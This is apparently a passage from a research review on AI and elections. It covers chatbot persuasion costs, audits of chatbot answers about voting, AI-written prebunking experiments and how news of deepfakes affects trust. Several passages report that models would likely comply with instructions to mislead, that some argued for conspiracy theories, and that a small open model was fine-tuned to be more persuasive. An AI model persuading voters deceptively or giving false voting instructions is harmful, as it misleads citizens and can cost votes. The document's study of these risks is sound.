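Chen and colleagues then simulated what a campaign would have to spend in the real world. Hedrih (2026), reporting on the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the cost per persuaded voter as $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. At those prices, $5 million would persuade about 67,000 to 104,000 voters with chatbots and 50,000 with traditional methods.

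The researchers concluded that traditional methods are still much easier to expand because a chatbot campaign would first have to find enough people willing to chat. A television ad plays whether or not the viewer is interested. In the chatbot experiments, the typical participant wrote four messages totaling 90 to 100 words. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire required far less of its audience, since it could play to an answering machine.

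The cost estimates for chatbots are probably out of date and too high. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they changed political attitudes more than campaign ads did. If starting a conversation costs the same, a more persuasive model lowers the cost per persuaded voter, but it does not increase the number of people willing to talk.

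A company whose chatbot people already use would not have to find an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Costello and colleagues warn that if the designers of such systems instructed their models to mislead people, the models would probably comply and succeed. This risk differs from that of a campaign or foreign agency setting up its own chatbot, because the company would have to decide to do it or someone else would need control of its system.

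### From paid conversations to voter confidence

In 2018, four tweets alleging election fraud lowered voter confidence by 0.15 SD. If a conversation is about 50% more effective than a static message, as it was with GPT-4.5, a chatbot making the same accusations might lower confidence by about 0.22 SD. In a group where 50% of people were confident, that would leave about 41% confident. This is a rough guess, because a chatbot lacks the standing that politicians have with their supporters, though it may provoke less resistance among their opponents.

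If only one voter in 20 had such a conversation, average confidence in the electorate would fall by about 0.01 SD.

Some evidence suggests that interactive AI can change people's general confidence in elections, not just their belief in a particular story. The 2024 course with an AI tutor raised this confidence among conservative Republicans. But they were learning true facts over many lessons, so the result is weak evidence of what a short conversation meant to lower confidence would do.

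The way researchers chose participants probably makes chatbots look more powerful than they would be in an election. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments had picked a theory they were unsure about, but many voters have already made up their minds about elections. Some have complete confidence in the count, as nearly half of the Americans in the 2022 prebunking experiment did, while others are convinced of fraud and have little confidence left to lose. A chatbot would have the most room to change the views of people in between, and a campaign could not easily identify them.

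All the studies also recruited people who had agreed to take surveys, usually for money. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* pointed out that the participants had chosen to take part and knew they were in an experiment. Payment may matter less than it seems, though. The British participants earned their fee after two turns but continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes, so many people seem happy to keep talking about politics with a chatbot once they start.

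Suspicion might also weaken the effect outside an experiment. Nature Asia (2025) describes the American participants in the election study as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, but the supplement by Lin and colleagues, which is the better source, records that they were told the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. If the supplement is right, the participants had less reason to be on their guard than voters who come across a political chatbot during a campaign.

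The models in the main experiments are old by now. Newer models are more persuasive than campaign ads, according to the 2026 benchmark, but at least one is much less willing to mislead than the older models. In a fourth experiment, added in a later version of their paper, Costello and colleagues found that several leading models would still argue for conspiracy theories, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused. The chatbot conversations in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests are consistent with this finding.

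Refusals by commercial models protect the people who use those models, but they don't stop someone from running a different one. Hackenburg and colleagues used extra training to make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Whoever ran such a model could decide what it argued for, but would still have to get voters to talk to it.

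## Wrong answers from chatbots to questions about voting

Voters also ask chatbots practical questions, such as when the polls close or which documents to bring. If the chatbot answers incorrectly, the voter gets false voting instructions even though nobody set out to deceive them. Researchers have tested these answers repeatedly since 2024, and their estimates of the share that are wrong range from 0% to 51%.

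### The 2024 test

The highest and oldest estimate comes from a January 2024 test in which more than 40 election officials and AI experts asked five language models 26 questions. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports that most raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful.

Llama 2, a model from Meta, gave testers the answer that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. Four of the five models wrongly answered that registration in Nevada closed weeks before the election, and left out the same-day registration that the state introduced in 2019. An unregistered Nevadan who asked in the last week of the campaign could have concluded that it was too late to vote.

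These results are a poor guide to current chatbots because the models are several generations old. The testers also used an application programming interface (API), which lets software developers connect to a model, rather than the apps that the public uses. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" for this reason and said its consumer chatbot had mostly directed people to official sources when given the same questions.

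### Audits before the 2026 midterms

Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, tested chatbots and Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Bode and Groome report that answers to most questions about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, and some models refused to answer.

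States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google AI. In September and October 2025, researchers asked how to register and when the primary and general elections were. They found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026 they asked a longer list of questions about three states and found no errors.

The improvement is probably real, but the 0% error rate overstates it. In early February, Google's AI feature began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which can hardly contain a factual error. At least 79 of the 402 responses in the second round were such lists. Even if the other 323 were all written answers, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1%.

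The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, ran a harder test in June 2026. It asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). It chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so the results do not estimate accuracy nationwide. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete or unclear.

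Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the largest audit from Dewey Digital, part of a consulting firm. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the audit covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products. Most of the question types concerned candidates and races. For voting procedures, 13.9% of a sample of answers from October were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers in the sample could seriously mislead a voter, who might then act too late, turn up at the polls on the wrong date or leave out part of the process.

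| Audit | Date of test | Questions | Outdated or inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | autumn 2025 | registration and election dates, six states | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | early 2026 | wider range, three states | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | practical questions, ten higher-risk states | 12% (English), 18% (Spanish) |
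| Greene (Bode and Groome) | reported November 2026 | time, place, manner and eligibility | about 5% to 8% |
| Innovating for the Public Good (Gardner) | October 2026 | voting procedures | 13.9% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation in error rates seems to come from differences in the questions asked. ChatGPT made no errors in States United's second round, yet about one in ten of its answers on voting in the October sample was wrong or outdated. The date of a general election is the same everywhere and appears on thousands of websites. De la Fuente and colleagues asked about rules that depend on a voter's circumstances or had recently changed, such as how long Arizonans have to fix a signature that officials cannot verify. Five of the six models gave the old deadline.

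The definition of an error matters almost as much. De la Fuente and colleagues could have reported an error rate of 12% or 29% for the same English answers, depending on whether they counted incomplete answers as errors. States United scored an answer as inaccurate if any claim in it was wrong, but counted omissions separately. In States United's second round, ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, but these omissions did not raise the error rate.

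Refusals can raise or lower a chatbot's measured error rate, depending on how they are counted. *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report that 48% of the guides did not name a congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. The error rate is 22% of the guides that named a district but only about 11% of all guides. A chatbot that often declines to answer looks accurate by the second measure, though its users may not get the information they asked for.

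Chatbots answer questions about voting less well in Spanish than in English. In de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers, mostly because the Spanish answers left out more. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

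The dispute over testing through APIs has also continued. In the October sample, one in three of the voting answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, the worst result Gardner reports for any product. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of their testing through the API, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR reporting. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. De la Fuente and colleagues also used APIs for five of their six models and acknowledge that voters might see different answers.

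### How many people receive a wrong answer

An error rate has to be multiplied by the number of people who ask. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey in mid-October were using chatbots for this purpose. Suppose each of them asked one question about how to vote, and 5% to 8% of the answers were wrong, as in Greene's audit. Then the share of adults misinformed is

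0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% to 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.6%,

or between 1.1 and 1.7 million people if there are about 270 million adults.

However, only 40% of the 8% wanted information about registration, polling places or voting by mail, while 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). So 3.2% of adults asked about voting procedures, which lowers the estimate to between 0.16% and 0.26%.

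One question each may be too few. If a person asks *k* questions and each answer has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 8% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, someone who asks it three questions has a 22% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it overstates the risk when someone asks about the same deadline three times.

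Estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary even more. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up such information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 15% of registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. Pew asked about chatbots and one particular election, so its figure probably leaves out many people who only read the AI summary above their search results. States United cites another Pew finding, that 60% of adults read such summaries.

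| Assumptions | Adults asking about procedures | Wrong answers | Adults misinformed | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbot users in Pew's survey, one question each | 8% | 5% to 8% | 0.4% to 0.6% | 1.1 to 1.7 million |
| Only those who asked about procedures | 3.2% | 5% to 8% | 0.16% to 0.26% | 430,000 to 690,000 |
| Same people, three questions each | 3.2% | 22% get at least one | 0.7% | 1.9 million |
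| Same people, one question, only errors that could mislead a voter | 3.2% | 5.9% | 0.19% | 510,000 |
| Two in five adults use AI, 40% of them for procedures | 16% | 13.9% | 2.2% | 6 million |

The last row is a pessimistic estimate because it combines the 13.9% error rate from the October sample with a much broader measure of use than Pew's 8%.

### Errors that could cost a vote

Many wrong answers would not stop anyone from voting. Someone whose AI voter guide lists the wrong House candidates will find the right ones on the ballot. Every model that de la Fuente and colleagues tested answered in at least one language that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot for a missing or wrong date on the envelope. A court had ended that rule in 2025, but a voter who believes it still applies will date the envelope.

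Other errors are more serious. In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave election day as Wednesday, 4 November 2026, the day after the actual election. NPR reported a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real ones. The outdated Arizona answers gave voters five business days after the election to fix a signature. The law allowed five calendar days, so a voter who relied on the chatbot could have arrived on Tuesday for a deadline that had passed on Sunday. That voter would have lost their vote, but the error could affect only the few people whose signatures officials had questioned.

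Few of the people who receive a dangerous answer would lose their vote. False information about timing halved turnout in Barton's mock election on a university campus, but real election dates appear in the news, on posters and in letters from the election office. Chatbots also often add a warning or a link to an official source. If one in ten of the 510,000 people in the table lost their vote, the national total would be about 51,000, or roughly 120 per House district. One in ten is a guess, and one in a hundred would be just as easy to defend.

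Unlike the Canadian calls, chatbot errors are not targeted at one party's supporters, but the losses would still fall more heavily on some groups. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. Spanish speakers also get less reliable answers.

The estimate also leaves out the votes that chatbots may add. Most answers are right, and some people who would not have read a county website may vote because a chatbot told them how to register. A fair comparison would be with what people would otherwise have believed, some of which would have come from outdated web pages and mistaken friends. Chatbots could therefore mislead hundreds of thousands of people and still raise turnout overall.

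### Questions about fraud

Chatbots do much better when people ask about election conspiracy theories, which matter more for voter confidence. In the Brennan Center's study, which ran from February to August 2026, researchers presented six chatbots with false claims from election deniers' social media feeds. Ahmed reports that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed, although they made some factual mistakes. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

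De la Fuente and colleagues found much the same when they asked leading questions about fraud. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only 1% or 2%. They were less reliable on vaguer subjects. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. Journalists have rebutted the famous stories from 2020 many times, so the models have plenty of material to draw on. These tests do not show how chatbots would handle a new rumour about one county, which journalists would not yet have rebutted.

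Brennan Center researchers asked chatbots whether AI-made images, such as one of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. They still failed after a California law began requiring AI companies to offer the public free detection tools. These errors matter because 71% of the people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information were checking things they had seen or heard elsewhere. A voter who doubts a fabricated picture of ballot stuffing may end up more convinced if a chatbot says it looks genuine than if they had never asked.

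### Effects on turnout and confidence

The researchers in these audits scored the chatbots' answers but did not measure what voters did or believed after reading them. States United describes its study as "descriptive rather than causal". De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that chatbot errors could affect both voter confidence and people's ability to vote, but they tested neither effect. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned test of an AI assistant that draws on verified ballot data. The test's stated aim is to find out whether the assistant gives voters the knowledge they need, which is closer to measuring an effect on voters but does not measure turnout.

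Researchers could measure the effect on turnout without lying to anyone. They could randomly encourage some voters to put their questions to an ordinary chatbot and others to use their state's election website, then check voting records to see who voted. But the study would need to be very large. If 5.9% of chatbot users received a dangerous answer and one in ten of those didn't vote as a result, turnout would differ by about 0.6 percentage points. With turnout near 50%, detecting that difference would take about 110,000 people in each group, even if everyone followed the instructions and the official websites contained no errors.

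Voter confidence would be harder to study, because the harm would probably come later and affect few people. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline and officials turn them away, the voter may blame the chatbot, or may suspect the election office of keeping people like them from voting. A survey would have to find those voters after the election and ask which explanation they believe.

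## AI-written prebunking in the 2024 US election

Election offices could also use AI to rebut false claims before most voters hear them. Mitchell Linegar, Betsy Sinclair, Sander van der Linden and R. Michael Alvarez tested this twice during the 2024 presidential campaign. In both experiments, participants read AI-written prebunking and, minutes later, real articles promoting the rumours it rebutted. Carey and colleagues had not shown participants such articles when they tested human-written prebunking.

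The researchers preregistered the two experiments separately and drew a separate sample for each from YouGov's panel. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 4,293 registered voters between 7 and 14 August 2024 and 3,520 of them again between 21 and 26 August. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024 and 4,385 of them again between 11 and 15 November, after Donald Trump had won. Neither paper reports whether anyone took part in both experiments. A small overlap would hardly matter, but two experiments by one team are weaker confirmation than two by different teams.

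### One prompt for five rumours

For the August experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a long prompt, facts from CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page and an article promoting a rumour. The prompt asked for a warning about election misinformation, a short and exaggerated version of the rumour, and a factual rebuttal. The exaggerated version is the "weakened dose" in the comparison with vaccination.

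The researchers developed the prompt using a single rumour, that widespread voter fraud had changed election results. They read each draft, revised the prompt and ran it again until the article needed no editing. They then applied the final prompt to rumours about voter rolls, hacking, late-counted ballots and faulty voting machines, and used the resulting articles without further review.

The article on voter rolls began with an invented report of more than 10,000 registered voters aged 150 or older. It then explained that officials often enter a placeholder such as 1 January 1900 when they don't know someone's date of birth, and that 2,000 unusual birth dates among 5 million registrations would be only 0.04%. The hacking article described how officials test and certify voting machines. The article on late-counted ballots explained that mail ballots in some areas lean Democratic, so a candidate's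 lead can change as officials count different kinds of ballot.

Human review did not catch every mistake. The article on voter fraud described a recount in Maricopa County that added 99 votes to Joe Biden's total and subtracted 261 from Donald Trump's. It put these changes at 0.0017% of the county's 2.1 million votes, but the correct figure is about 0.017%. The error doesn't weaken the argument, though a suspicious reader who checked the figure might trust the rest of the article less.

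Four of the five articles promoting the rumours retold stories from around the 2020 election that journalists had rebutted many times before the experiment, although Linegar and colleagues describe the rumours as new to the AI. The results therefore don't show how well the prompt would work on a rumour that had only just appeared.

### What the rumours did on their own

The study randomly assigned each participant one of the five rumours and either the matching prebunking article or a placebo about remote work and city planning. Claude also wrote the placebo, in the same style, with sensational claims about empty city centres followed by facts and advice to check sources. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the election content rather than that of a general reminder to be sceptical.

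All participants then read a two-to-three-minute article from the right-wing news site Breitbart that promoted their rumour. Before and after reading it, they rated from 0 to 10 their belief in the rumour and their confidence that officials would accurately count ballots across the country.

In the placebo group, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32, and confidence in the national count fell from 6.62 to 6.25. That fall is about 0.12 SD, close to the 0.15 SD that four fraud tweets caused in 2018. The 0.12 SD estimate is less reliable because everyone read a Breitbart article, which left no unexposed group for comparison, and some of the change may come from answering the same question twice.

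The table gives the percentage of each group who scored above 5, which counts as believing the rumour or being confident in the election.

| Party and first article | Believed rumour: before | After | Follow-up | Confident: before | After | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, placebo | 20.6 | 24.2 | 18.8 | 92.5 | 89.4 | 91.8 |
| Democrats, prebunking | 20.7 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 93.7 |
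| Independents, placebo | 39.7 | 44.3 | 40.0 | 64.7 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| Independents, prebunking | 42.7 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Republicans, placebo | 75.8 | 81.6 | 75.6 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| Republicans, prebunking | 75.7 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 49.3 | 44.8 | 47.3 |

The rumours' effects had disappeared by the follow-up, a week or more later. In the placebo group as a whole, the share of confident people fell from 68.4% to 63.9% and then rose to 69.3%. Boudreau and colleagues could not establish whether confidence also recovered among viewers of Trump's fraud video.

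The voter-roll rumour was the most persuasive of the five. Among Democrats who read it without prebunking, the share who believed it rose from 19.6% to 31.0%, then fell to 17.3% by the follow-up. This was the largest change among Democrats for any of the rumours, and the average rise was only 3.6 points. The group had only about 160 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of six or seven points.

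Chance differences between such small groups can easily look like effects. For example, among Republicans assigned the rumour about late-counted ballots, 37.5% of the placebo group and 50.3% of the prebunking group were confident in the election before reading anything.

### What the prebunking prevented

Average belief in the rumour among people who had read the prebunking barely changed, going from 4.85 to 4.78. Their confidence fell from 6.69 to 6.52, about half as far as in the placebo group. After adjusting for earlier answers and personal characteristics, Linegar and colleagues estimated that, compared with the placebo, prebunking lowered belief by 0.55 points and left confidence 0.19 points higher, a difference of only about 0.06 SD.

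The benefit depended on how persuasive the rumour was. The Breitbart article on voter rolls gave exact figures, including 2,398 registered voters in New Jersey who appeared to be 105 or older. It raised average belief by 1.01 points in the placebo group but by only 0.05 points among people who already knew about placeholder dates. The article on late-counted ballots produced no average increase for prebunking to prevent, perhaps because the expert it quoted admitted having no evidence of misconduct.

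The estimated gain in confidence was 0.17 points among Democrats, 0.18 among independents and 0.22 among Republicans. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 points or more between parties, so it may have missed smaller ones. The results are evidence against a backlash among Republicans, whose belief in the rumours fell after they read the prebunking.

By the follow-up, the effect on belief had shrunk to 0.17 points but was still significant. The effect on confidence was 0.015 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to +0.12, which excludes the full initial gain. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026), a press release about the version in *Royal Society Open Science*, describes the protection of confidence as "still measurable a week later". In the earlier version of the paper, that was true of belief in the rumours but not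 of confidence.

The gap in confidence closed largely because the placebo group recovered. Prebunking may therefore be most useful against rumours that appear just before people vote or officials certify a result, when a loss of trust lasting a few days could matter.

### Human-reviewed and purely AI-written articles

Linegar told Caltech that purely AI-written articles were "just as effective" as those that had received human feedback. The evidence is weaker than his statement suggests, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to reviewed and unreviewed articles about the same rumour. Only the article on voter fraud was reviewed, so they had to compare its effect with those of the articles about the other four rumours. They had not preregistered this comparison.

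| Article | Rumours | Effect on belief | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-reviewed | voter fraud | −0.48 | +0.31 |
| Purely AI-written | the other four | −0.57 | +0.16 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. For confidence, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 points worse for the unreviewed articles to 0.07 points better, so they could have been as effective as the reviewed articles or much less effective. Even a clear difference might have come from the rumours rather than the reviewing.

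"Purely AI-written" also understates the human work, since experts refined the prompt and chose the official facts. The researchers did not test an article written entirely by people, so the experiment cannot show whether AI prebunking is as good as human-written prebunking. The results do suggest that experts can reuse one prepared prompt for several related rumours, which would save time if many appeared at once.

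### The second experiment and Trump's victory

In October, Linegar and colleagues switched to GPT-4o and to new articles about non-citizens voting and dead or impossibly old people on voter rolls. Most participants received prebunking from a chatbot, while some read it as an article. The placebo groups read or talked about making a plan to vote and about laws that bar people with serious criminal convictions from voting. These topics might themselves affect trust in elections, though the researchers found little sign that they did.

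After reading the rumour articles, the placebo group believed their assigned rumour 0.19 points more than before, while the prebunking group believed it 0.13 points less. The table shows the effects of prebunking compared with the placebo, again on scales of 0 to 10.

| Group | Belief: before election | Belief: after election | Confidence: before election | Confidence: after election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
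| Everyone | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | −0.29 | −0.07 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Independents | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Republicans | −0.31 | −0.19 | +0.25 | +0.06 |

Prebunking's effect on belief lasted past the election, but the remaining gain of 0.08 points in confidence was not significant. Prebunking had initially raised confidence in the national count, but it did not significantly raise confidence in the count of participants' own votes or their county's votes.

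About a third of the randomly assigned participants did not finish the first survey, with slightly more dropping out of the prebunking group. If the most distrustful people left that group, prebunking would look more effective than it was. The researchers calculated how much dropout could have affected the result, and even their lowest estimate of the initial gain was slightly above zero.

#### How the winner effect complicates the result

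Trump's victory changed confidence far more than the prebunking did. Before the election, Republicans scored 0.18 points below Democrats with similar characteristics and earlier answers, but afterwards they scored 0.82 points above. This one-point swing is six times the initial gain from prebunking.

Both experimental groups learned who had won, so the winner effect does not by itself favour one of them. But it makes a small difference between them harder to detect, because people's earlier answers predict their later ones less well. The standard error of the estimate rose from 0.039 to 0.070 points after the election, whereas in August it rose only from 0.046 to 0.054 between the two surveys. Even if the whole gain of 0.16 points had lasted, the November survey would have missed it more than one time in three, and it would have missed a gain half that size about four times in five.

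Victory could also have removed a real benefit. Prebunking can do little for Republicans who already trust the count because their candidate won.

Most of the initial gain in confidence had probably gone by the follow-ups. The precision-weighted average of the two follow-up estimates is a remaining gain of 0.04 points (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to +0.12). The gain faded in August without an election, so the winner effect, which the researchers suggest as the reason for the fading, is not needed to explain the November result.

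### Article or chatbot

The researchers assigned 4,808 people to the chatbot and 624 to the article. The chatbot followed a script in which it introduced each rumour, gave the same rebuttal as the article and asked for the person's reaction. One AI component interpreted each message, another decided whether to move on to the next question, and a third wrote the reply.

| Format | Effect on belief | Effect on confidence |
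|---|---|---|
| Article | −0.66 | +0.02 |
| Chatbot | −0.29 | +0.20 |

These estimates from a simple analysis suggest that the article was better at reducing belief in the rumour and the chatbot at raising confidence. Neither difference is statistically significant, although the one for belief comes very close. Because so few people read the article, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.5 points in belief and 0.3 in confidence, both larger than the overall effects of prebunking. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the two formats work equally well.

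About 31% of the people assigned to the chatbot sent fewer than three messages. When the researchers excluded them, along with people who had barely looked at their article, the immediate effect on belief grew from 0.32 to 0.46 points. But the remaining participants were no longer a random selection, since 71% of the placebo group engaged with the chatbot, compared with 67% of the prebunking group.

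In the British experiments on policy opinions, conversations with chatbots were more persuasive than written messages. But those chatbots could choose their own arguments, while the prebunking chatbot had to deliver a fixed set of facts. An election office with little money would probably do better with an article than a chatbot, because an article costs less and staff can check it before anyone reads it. Linegar's team offers a public tool that drafts such articles and, according to Caltech, is developing chatbots with state officials.

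### A small trial with ChatGPT

A University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, tested whether a conversation could weaken an existing belief. Fifteen adults had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT respectfully challenged claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Ten others had a similar conversation about the best genre of music. The median change in strength of belief, certainty about that belief, openness to counterevidence and trust in AI was zero in both groups.

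With groups of 15 and 10, the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × √(1/15 + 1/10) ≈ 1.1 SD.

The August prebunking lowered belief in rumours by 0.23 standard deviations, about a fifth of that. Reliably detecting an effect this small takes about 300 people in each group, so the Maryland study would almost certainly have missed it.

A message can affect confidence even when the median change is zero. In the August experiment, the median change was zero in both groups, but their average changes differed significantly because the confidence of a minority of people had changed.

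ChatGPT also strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so participants did not all receive the same treatment. The second prebunking experiment used a scripted chatbot partly to avoid this problem.

The Maryland study concludes that brief factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs rooted in distrust or party loyalty, and recommends testing several sessions instead. Its data are too sparse to support the conclusion about brief rebuttals. Stagnaro and colleagues tested a course with an AI tutor, and their results are much better evidence that sustained teaching can work.

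## How learning about AI deception affects trust in elections

People who often hear that AI fakes are everywhere can lose confidence in elections without seeing one. This is a problem for officials and journalists, because warning people about AI deception also spreads the idea that nothing can be trusted.

*Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports a poll of more than 2,000 UK voters by the think tank Demos before the May 2026 local elections, in which 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated material about a candidate or politician. This figure is better evidence of what voters believe they saw than of what they actually saw, because participants in the Utah experiment suspected real videos about as often as deepfakes.

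### Where the fear comes from

Americans were worried about AI fakes before a famous one appeared in a US election. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 US adults for *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* in August 2023, five months before the fake Biden call. They found that 44.6% were very concerned that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election, and another 38.8% were somewhat concerned.

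Only about a third of respondents had used a tool such as ChatGPT, and their level of concern did not differ significantly from that of the rest. Concern was more common among people who followed news about AI more often and among the half who got such news from television. The television audience's odds of being concerned were 1.47 times those of everyone else. This is a modest difference. If 80% of the others were concerned, about 85% of the television audience would be.

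The evidence against television in particular is weak, because the estimate for print was almost the same size, though not statistically significant. Worried people may also seek out news about AI, and a single survey cannot show whether the worry or the news came first.

People can fear AI's effect on elections and still trust the vote count. *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions* (Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 3,600 Australians taken shortly before the May 2025 federal election. In it, 43.9% expected generative AI to make elections less fair, while 10.5% expected it to make them fairer. The question first mentioned that some people worry about the technology's risks, which may have encouraged pessimistic answers. After the election, Australians still expressed strong confidence in vote counting and in the fairness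 of election officials.

Australians who worried about AI were less satisfied with democracy and less confident in the federal government. This may be because people who distrust the government are more inclined to distrust new technology.

### Reading about deceptive campaigns

An experiment can show whether news about AI deception lowers trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports one from June 2024 that randomly divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. One group read that candidates from all parties use AI to make videos of opponents doing or saying things they never did or said. Another read about AI that drafts emails and speeches, a third read about AI that tailors messages to individual voters, and the comparison group read nothing.

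The researchers preregistered the experiment. The table shows how people who read about deception differed from the comparison group, on scales of 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are fair | −0.10 | −0.28 to 0.08 |
| Worry about AI in campaigns | +0.74 | 0.52 to 0.95 |
| Campaigns should not use AI | +0.65 | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| Support for stricter oversight of AI in elections | +0.61 | 0.39 to 0.82 |
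| AI reduces personal control | +0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |

Reading about AI deception did not significantly change how fair people thought elections were, but it clearly made them more worried and more supportive of regulation. Among those who read about it, 38% wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of the comparison group.

This null result does not rule out an effect as large as that of the 2018 fraud tweets. Perceived fairness fell by an estimated 0.07 SD, and the confidence interval includes a fall of 0.19 SD. An experiment this precise would fail to detect a true fall of 0.15 SD about one time in three. A quarter of the people who read about deception failed a question about what they had read, so the effect on attentive readers may have been larger.

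The fairness score also covers more than voter confidence. It combines responses to three statements: that the country conducts its elections fairly, that most campaigns compete fairly, and that campaigns often break the law to win (scored in reverse). Someone who has just read that candidates fabricate videos has good reason to think less of campaigns, even if they still trust the vote count.

#### A larger experiment by party

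Later that month, Jungherr and colleagues ran another experiment with 4,451 people, split about equally between Democrats, Republicans and independents. This time the text attributed the fake videos to one party. The table shows the change in perceived fairness compared with people who read nothing, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Readers | Democrats made the fakes | Republicans made the fakes |
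|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.16 (−0.33 to 0.01) | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.04) |
| Independents | −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.05) | −0.15 (−0.32 to 0.03) |
| Republicans | +0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) | +0.03 (−0.13 to 0.20) |

Two of the six differences are statistically significant, but neither would remain significant after a strict correction for making six comparisons. Still, the estimates for Democrats and independents are all negative, whichever party made the fakes. The average of the six differences is −0.105 points, almost the same as in the first experiment.

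Combining the two experiments gives a fall in the perceived fairness of elections of about 0.10 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.07 SD. That is half the effect that four tweets about fraud had on confidence in 2018. The calculation gives the three political groups in the second experiment equal weight. The researchers did not plan it, but it suggests that learning about AI deception slightly lowers perceived fairness, and that the first experiment was too small to detect the change.

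Republicans' ratings did not fall, and the reason is unclear. Their already low opinion of election fairness does not seem to explain it, because independents also had a low opinion and their ratings fell further.

Jungherr and colleagues found that learning about the deception did not substantially change how favourably people viewed either party. A campaign may therefore gain from using deepfakes even if they reduce trust in elections as a whole.

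#### Reach

A small effect could still matter, because a news story about AI fakes may reach many more people than any one fake does. If three-quarters of voters read such a story and each lost 0.07 SD of confidence on average, the loss across the electorate would be

0.75 × 0.07 ≈ 0.05 SD.

In the earlier example of a fabricated video that reached one voter in ten, the loss was only 0.015 SD.

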